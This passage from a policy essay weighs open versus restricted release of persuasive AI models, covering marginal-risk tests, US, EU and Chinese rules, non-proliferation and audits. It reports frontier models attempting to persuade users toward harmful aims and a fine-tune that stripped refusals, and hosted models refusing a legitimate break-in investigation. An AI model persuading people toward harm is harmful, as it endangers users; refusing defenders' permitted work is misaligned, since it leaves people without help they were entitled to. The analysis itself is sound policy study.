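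Now suppose a developer publishes a better model and 85 per cent of its drafts are usable. The campaign's cost falls to about $11,500. The new model saves the propagandist $32,500 compared with hired writers, but only $1,500 compared with the open model that was already available, and the marginal-risk test is based on this smaller saving.

Kapoor and colleagues object that Musser left out the cost of distributing the posts, which probably exceeds the cost of writing them. A propagandist also has to maintain accounts and avoid detection. The known campaigns support this objection, since most produced plenty of text but reached few readers.

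In conversation, chatbots add a great deal to what a campaign could do with hired staff. Professional canvassers cost the British experimenters about £33 per conversation and moved people less than AI did. But one more open model adds little to the chatbots people already have, because hosted models will argue either side of an ordinary political question and small open models can come fairly close to them in persuasiveness. A new open model would add the most if it were much better than existing ones at something hosted services try to prevent, such as gaining a victim's trust over several months in order to rob them.

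Developers can test how persuasive a model is before they release it. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open gpt-oss-120b model scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of biological knowledge, and that other open models did about as well. A similar test for persuasion would have to use a version of the model with extra training in persuasion, because a propagandist could add that training after release.

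The test has a serious weakness when developers apply it to one release at a time. *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* warns that small increases in risk can add up. If ten successive models each raise the harm from manipulation by 5 per cent, the total rises by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), although every developer can truthfully say its own model added little. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline year as well as with the previous release would reveal the trend. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the test leaves out the benefits of release and dangers nobody has thought of.

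The same reasoning applies to restrictions, which differ in how much power they add to what companies and governments already have. A duty to test a model before selling it adds little, while a licence that only one company can obtain adds a great deal, even if both rules have the same stated purpose.

### American policy on open models

NTIA (2024), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, considered whether to restrict the weights of powerful models, monitor them or simply promote openness. It recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but it wanted the government to keep the option of restricting future models. NTIA recognised that, with this approach, evidence of danger might appear only after a dangerous model is available.

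The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models more directly. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary programme for reviewing the most advanced models, partly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. In August, officials told companies that open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the exemption may be temporary.

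The government reviews models whose owners can already monitor their users and cut them off, but not models that nobody can withdraw, which is an odd division when the concern is manipulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both kinds.

Officials have discussed tougher measures against Chinese open models, including targeted bans. In November they were considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of such models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, but had stopped short of restrictions. That month a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy, often in ways that were hard to track. The two committees' chairmen wanted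 to ban them from federal systems and sensitive infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such a ban would protect government offices but would not stop propagandists from downloading the models.

Other lawmakers want more open models, provided they are American. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote open American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,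 2026).

Many of the companies in this argument would profit from the policy they support. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the large companies behind a letter against regulating open models have business interests in such models. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI, which had signed the letter, and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese models, which compete with theirs on price.

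American courts might also limit what Congress can do. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether the US constitution protects model weights as speech, and that any licensing system should include free speech protections in case it does.

### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union regulates manipulation more directly. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies to open models too, although the Act exempts them from some other duties. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, along with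 weapons, hacking and loss of control.

The ban could deter a company with European customers from selling a chatbot that tricks people into debt. It is less useful against political persuasion, because a regulator would have to show significant harm, and most individual messages have very little effect. A foreign intelligence service can ignore the ban.

China regulates public AI services but promotes the spread of open models abroad. Commey explains that companies offering AI to the Chinese public have duties concerning content, and that services able to influence public opinion must pass security assessments. These rules could help stop fraud, but they also give the government a say in what the country's AI assistants tell people about it. Restrictions on manipulators can therefore become a tool for the government, the most powerful of them.

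### Company policies and what hosted models will argue for

AI companies treat persuasion differently. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks with capability thresholds, and chose to rely on investigations of misuse and on rules for users, including limits on political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion, though the company's terms of use banned influence operations.

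A threshold works best when the danger comes from a jump in ability. But much of the danger from persuasive AI comes from running an ordinary chatbot on a huge scale, so rules about use seem at least as important. These rules bind only a company's customers, however, so a ban on political campaigning with ChatGPT does not stop OpenAI from slanting ChatGPT's answers.

Hosted models also often fail to refuse harmful requests. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a study for the safety organisation FAR.AI, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics. These ranged from arguing that cake is better than pie to encouraging the user to abduct people for ransom. The researchers used another model to classify whether each message attempted to persuade the user.

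GPT-4o refused requests on only 10 to 40 per cent of the topics that almost everyone would consider harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS. Claude 4 Opus was more cautious but still tried to persuade the user in about 30 per cent of cases on the worst topics. After researchers trained GPT-4o on harmful examples, it almost never refused, even when the topic was torture or mass murder. Customers can therefore remove a hosted model's safeguards too, if its owner sells further training and doesn't check how they use it.

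The study measured whether models would try to persuade people, not whether they succeeded, and companies have since replaced these models. It still shows that keeping a model on a company's computers does not protect people unless the company also trains it to refuse and watches for abuse. Hosting did make the problem easier to fix. After Kowal and colleagues told Google about the extreme cases, a later version of Gemini 2.5 agreed to argue for them less often, by over 50 percentage points.

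### What can one country do alone?

If American companies withhold a model, propagandists can use a Chinese one instead. Musser found that monitoring the users of hosted models adds little to a propagandist's costs when an open alternative exists. Since the best open models trail closed ones by months, restrictions in one country may not delay the spread of a capability for long. American controls on chip exports can slow the training of future Chinese models, but can't stop a company from publishing one it has already trained.

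Commey's model shows why it matters who is delayed. In its main example, well-resourced attackers take an average of 1.05 years to steal, copy or otherwise obtain an equivalent of a restricted model, while defenders take 1.43 years. The chance of obtaining one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average time. After one year, the chances are:

| Group | Has an equivalent despite the restriction | Increase if the developer had published |
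|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists who can't steal or copy a model | Close to 0% | Almost 100 points |

In this example, restriction gives a state's propagandists a head start over the people trying to stop them, but it also keeps out nearly all the opportunists. Commey chose the acquisition times for illustration, and each policy the paper compares is best under some assumptions. For persuasion, the last row probably matters most, because it includes small fraud rings, and many defenders need platform data and the public's attention more than a better model.

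A country that restricts only its own developers also affects whose models everyone else uses. If American companies stop publishing models while Chinese companies continue, more people will build on Chinese models, and what they build may have the same political slant. A government might reasonably accept this to delay a dangerous capability, but the case for delay is weaker for persuasion because existing open models are already persuasive.

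### Non-proliferation and the danger of a single winner

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes international limits that treat the most dangerous AI somewhat like nuclear material. To keep it from terrorists and other hostile groups, governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards. The proposal is mainly about weapons and hacking, but its controls would also limit who could run the most persuasive AI.

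Some writers don't want any one state to have sole control of AI. They expect the great powers to deter one another from seeking it by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote these writers' warning that AI-driven surveillance under a strategic monopoly "might enable an unshakable totalitarian regime". Amadori and colleagues also describe proposals from writers more willing to let one side win, in which democracies led by the United States gain a decisive lead and then press everyone else to accept non-proliferation.

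Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that winning a race to superintelligence could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) would let its first owner overpower any other country's armed forces. The few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. These people might belong to a company or part of the security services, and courts and legislatures would depend on their goodwill. Racing would make this worse because the winners would have developed the system quickly and in secret, without the public having any say.

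Katzke and Futerman recommend a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. In their example, each of two states gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state's better choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks the probability p that its rival will too is above 1/9, since 10p then exceeds 2p + (1 − p), and it should race if it thinks p is lower.

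This argument applies only partly to persuasion. A persuasive chatbot can't defeat an army, so whoever owns the best one has far less power than the winner that Katzke and Futerman describe. An agreement on persuasive AI would also be harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI, but a system for manipulating voters may be an ordinary chatbot with different instructions. Inspectors could count a country's chips without learning whether its chatbots were being used to manipulate voters.

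Their warning is still relevant to how non-proliferation is designed. Keeping a system from criminals doesn't require giving it to only one government. If several holders under different authorities had it, each would have less power over the public, but each additional holder would give thieves another place they could steal it from.

### Arrangements between one controller and everyone

A government could allow several competing companies to offer hosted models and require each to investigate fraud and influence operations. If one company slanted its answers, users could move to another. The companies would need to be in several countries, since one government could send all the companies in its country an order like the one Anthropic received in June. The rules would also have to be cheap enough for new companies to follow, or they would drive out smaller ones.

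Outside auditors could check whether a hosted assistant argues equally well for both sides. They would have it persuade one group of people in favour of a policy and another group against it, then compare the effects. If people's ratings vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, an audit would need about 930 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4.6-point difference, the size of AI's lead over elite debaters. It would need nearly 20,000 to have the same chance of detecting a one-point difference. An audit with about a thousand participants can therefore catch a large slant but would usually miss a small one. The auditors would also have to test the version that the public uses, without the company knowing which conversations are tests.

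Hosted access can hinder defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, investigated an AI agent's break-in to its systems. Commercial hosted models refused to analyse the attacker's commands because their safeguards treated the investigation as an attack, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. A hosted model could also refuse someone who asks for sample propaganda to test a detector. A hosted service would need a way to approve such work, and its owner would again decide who counts as a defender.

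Delayed release gives people time to study a model before anyone can download it. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 models in stages because it feared large-scale disinformation, and the largest came out 264 days after the first announcement. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse in that period. Z.AI recently released GLM-5.3 in stages too, first to vetted security partners, then to users of its hosted service, and finally to everyone as a download. Delayed release also limits how long a company has sole control of a model, provided that it publishes the model as promised, but the company may have a better one by then.

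Defenders could receive the model during the delay. Their head start is useful only if they finish their preparations before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's mathematical model, the probability that they do is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)), where μ and λ are the yearly rates at which defenders prepare and attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and attackers about a year (λ = 0.95), a six-month head start succeeds 52 per cent of the time. A one-year head start raises this to 64 per cent, and no head start can raise it above 68 per cent.

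Early access helps less against manipulation than against software flaws, because nobody can fix people's credulity the way developers fix software. A social network could use the time to get better at detecting false accounts, and phone makers could prepare warnings about new kinds of fraud, but these measures would reduce manipulation rather than prevent it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a broader approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence, especially those that don't need a central authority to decide who is good or what is true. One of his examples is Community Notes on the social network X, which displays a correction under a post only when users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This gives many people a defence without requiring the release of a new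 persuasive model. But it can be slow, and it doesn't protect someone talking privately to a fraudulent chatbot.

Limits on false accounts work whichever model a propagandist uses. In the earlier example, AI saved the propagandist about 31 cents a post. If a social network typically removes a false account after 20 posts, adding $6.20 to the cost of each account would cancel that saving. A network could do this with a refundable deposit or stricter checks on new accounts. Honest users would bear some of the burden too, and a rule that made everyone prove their identity would help a repressive government find its critics. A system that confirmed each user was a different real person, without recording who they were, would avoid much of this danger.

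None of these measures stops a company's own staff from slanting its assistant. To guard against that, the company could publish the rules its model is supposed to follow, so that outsiders can compare them with its answers. It could also require two people to approve every change to the model's instructions, keep a record that outside auditors can inspect, and protect employees who report secret changes. Davidson and colleagues fear AI with hidden loyalties, which is another reason for such checks. The checks would be hardest to enforce in a company whose government wanted the slant, which is also where they matter most.

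Checks on insiders and limits on false accounts are worth having whatever a country decides about open weights, because they address abuses that neither publishing nor withholding a model would stop. The other arrangements more directly trade off the danger from whoever controls a model against the danger from hostile users.

| Arrangement | Does it limit abuse by a controller? | Does it limit hostile use? | Can people reverse it? | Can a government enforce it? |
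|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | No | Yes, except by the controller and thieves | Only if the controller gives up power | Against domestic companies, but not foreign developers |
| Several regulated suppliers | Partly, if they answer to different governments | Partly, if they look for abuse | Yes | Mostly, while open alternatives weaken it |
| Hosted access with outside audit | Yes for large slants, poorly for small ones | Partly | Yes | Yes, if auditors can test the public version |
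| Delayed release | Partly, since the public gets an older model | Only during the delay | Until publication | Against domestic developers |
| Early access for defenders | Little | Partly, if they finish preparing in time | Until publication or a leak | Fairly easily, with few recipients |
| Limits on false accounts | No, and identity checks could increase it | Yes for false accounts, little for private chatbots | Yes, apart from identity data already collected | On large social networks |
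| Published rules and checks on insiders | Yes, if outsiders can inspect them | No | Yes | With difficulty if the government wants the abuse |
| Unrestricted release | Partly, since money and audiences stay unequal | No | No | Needs no enforcement |
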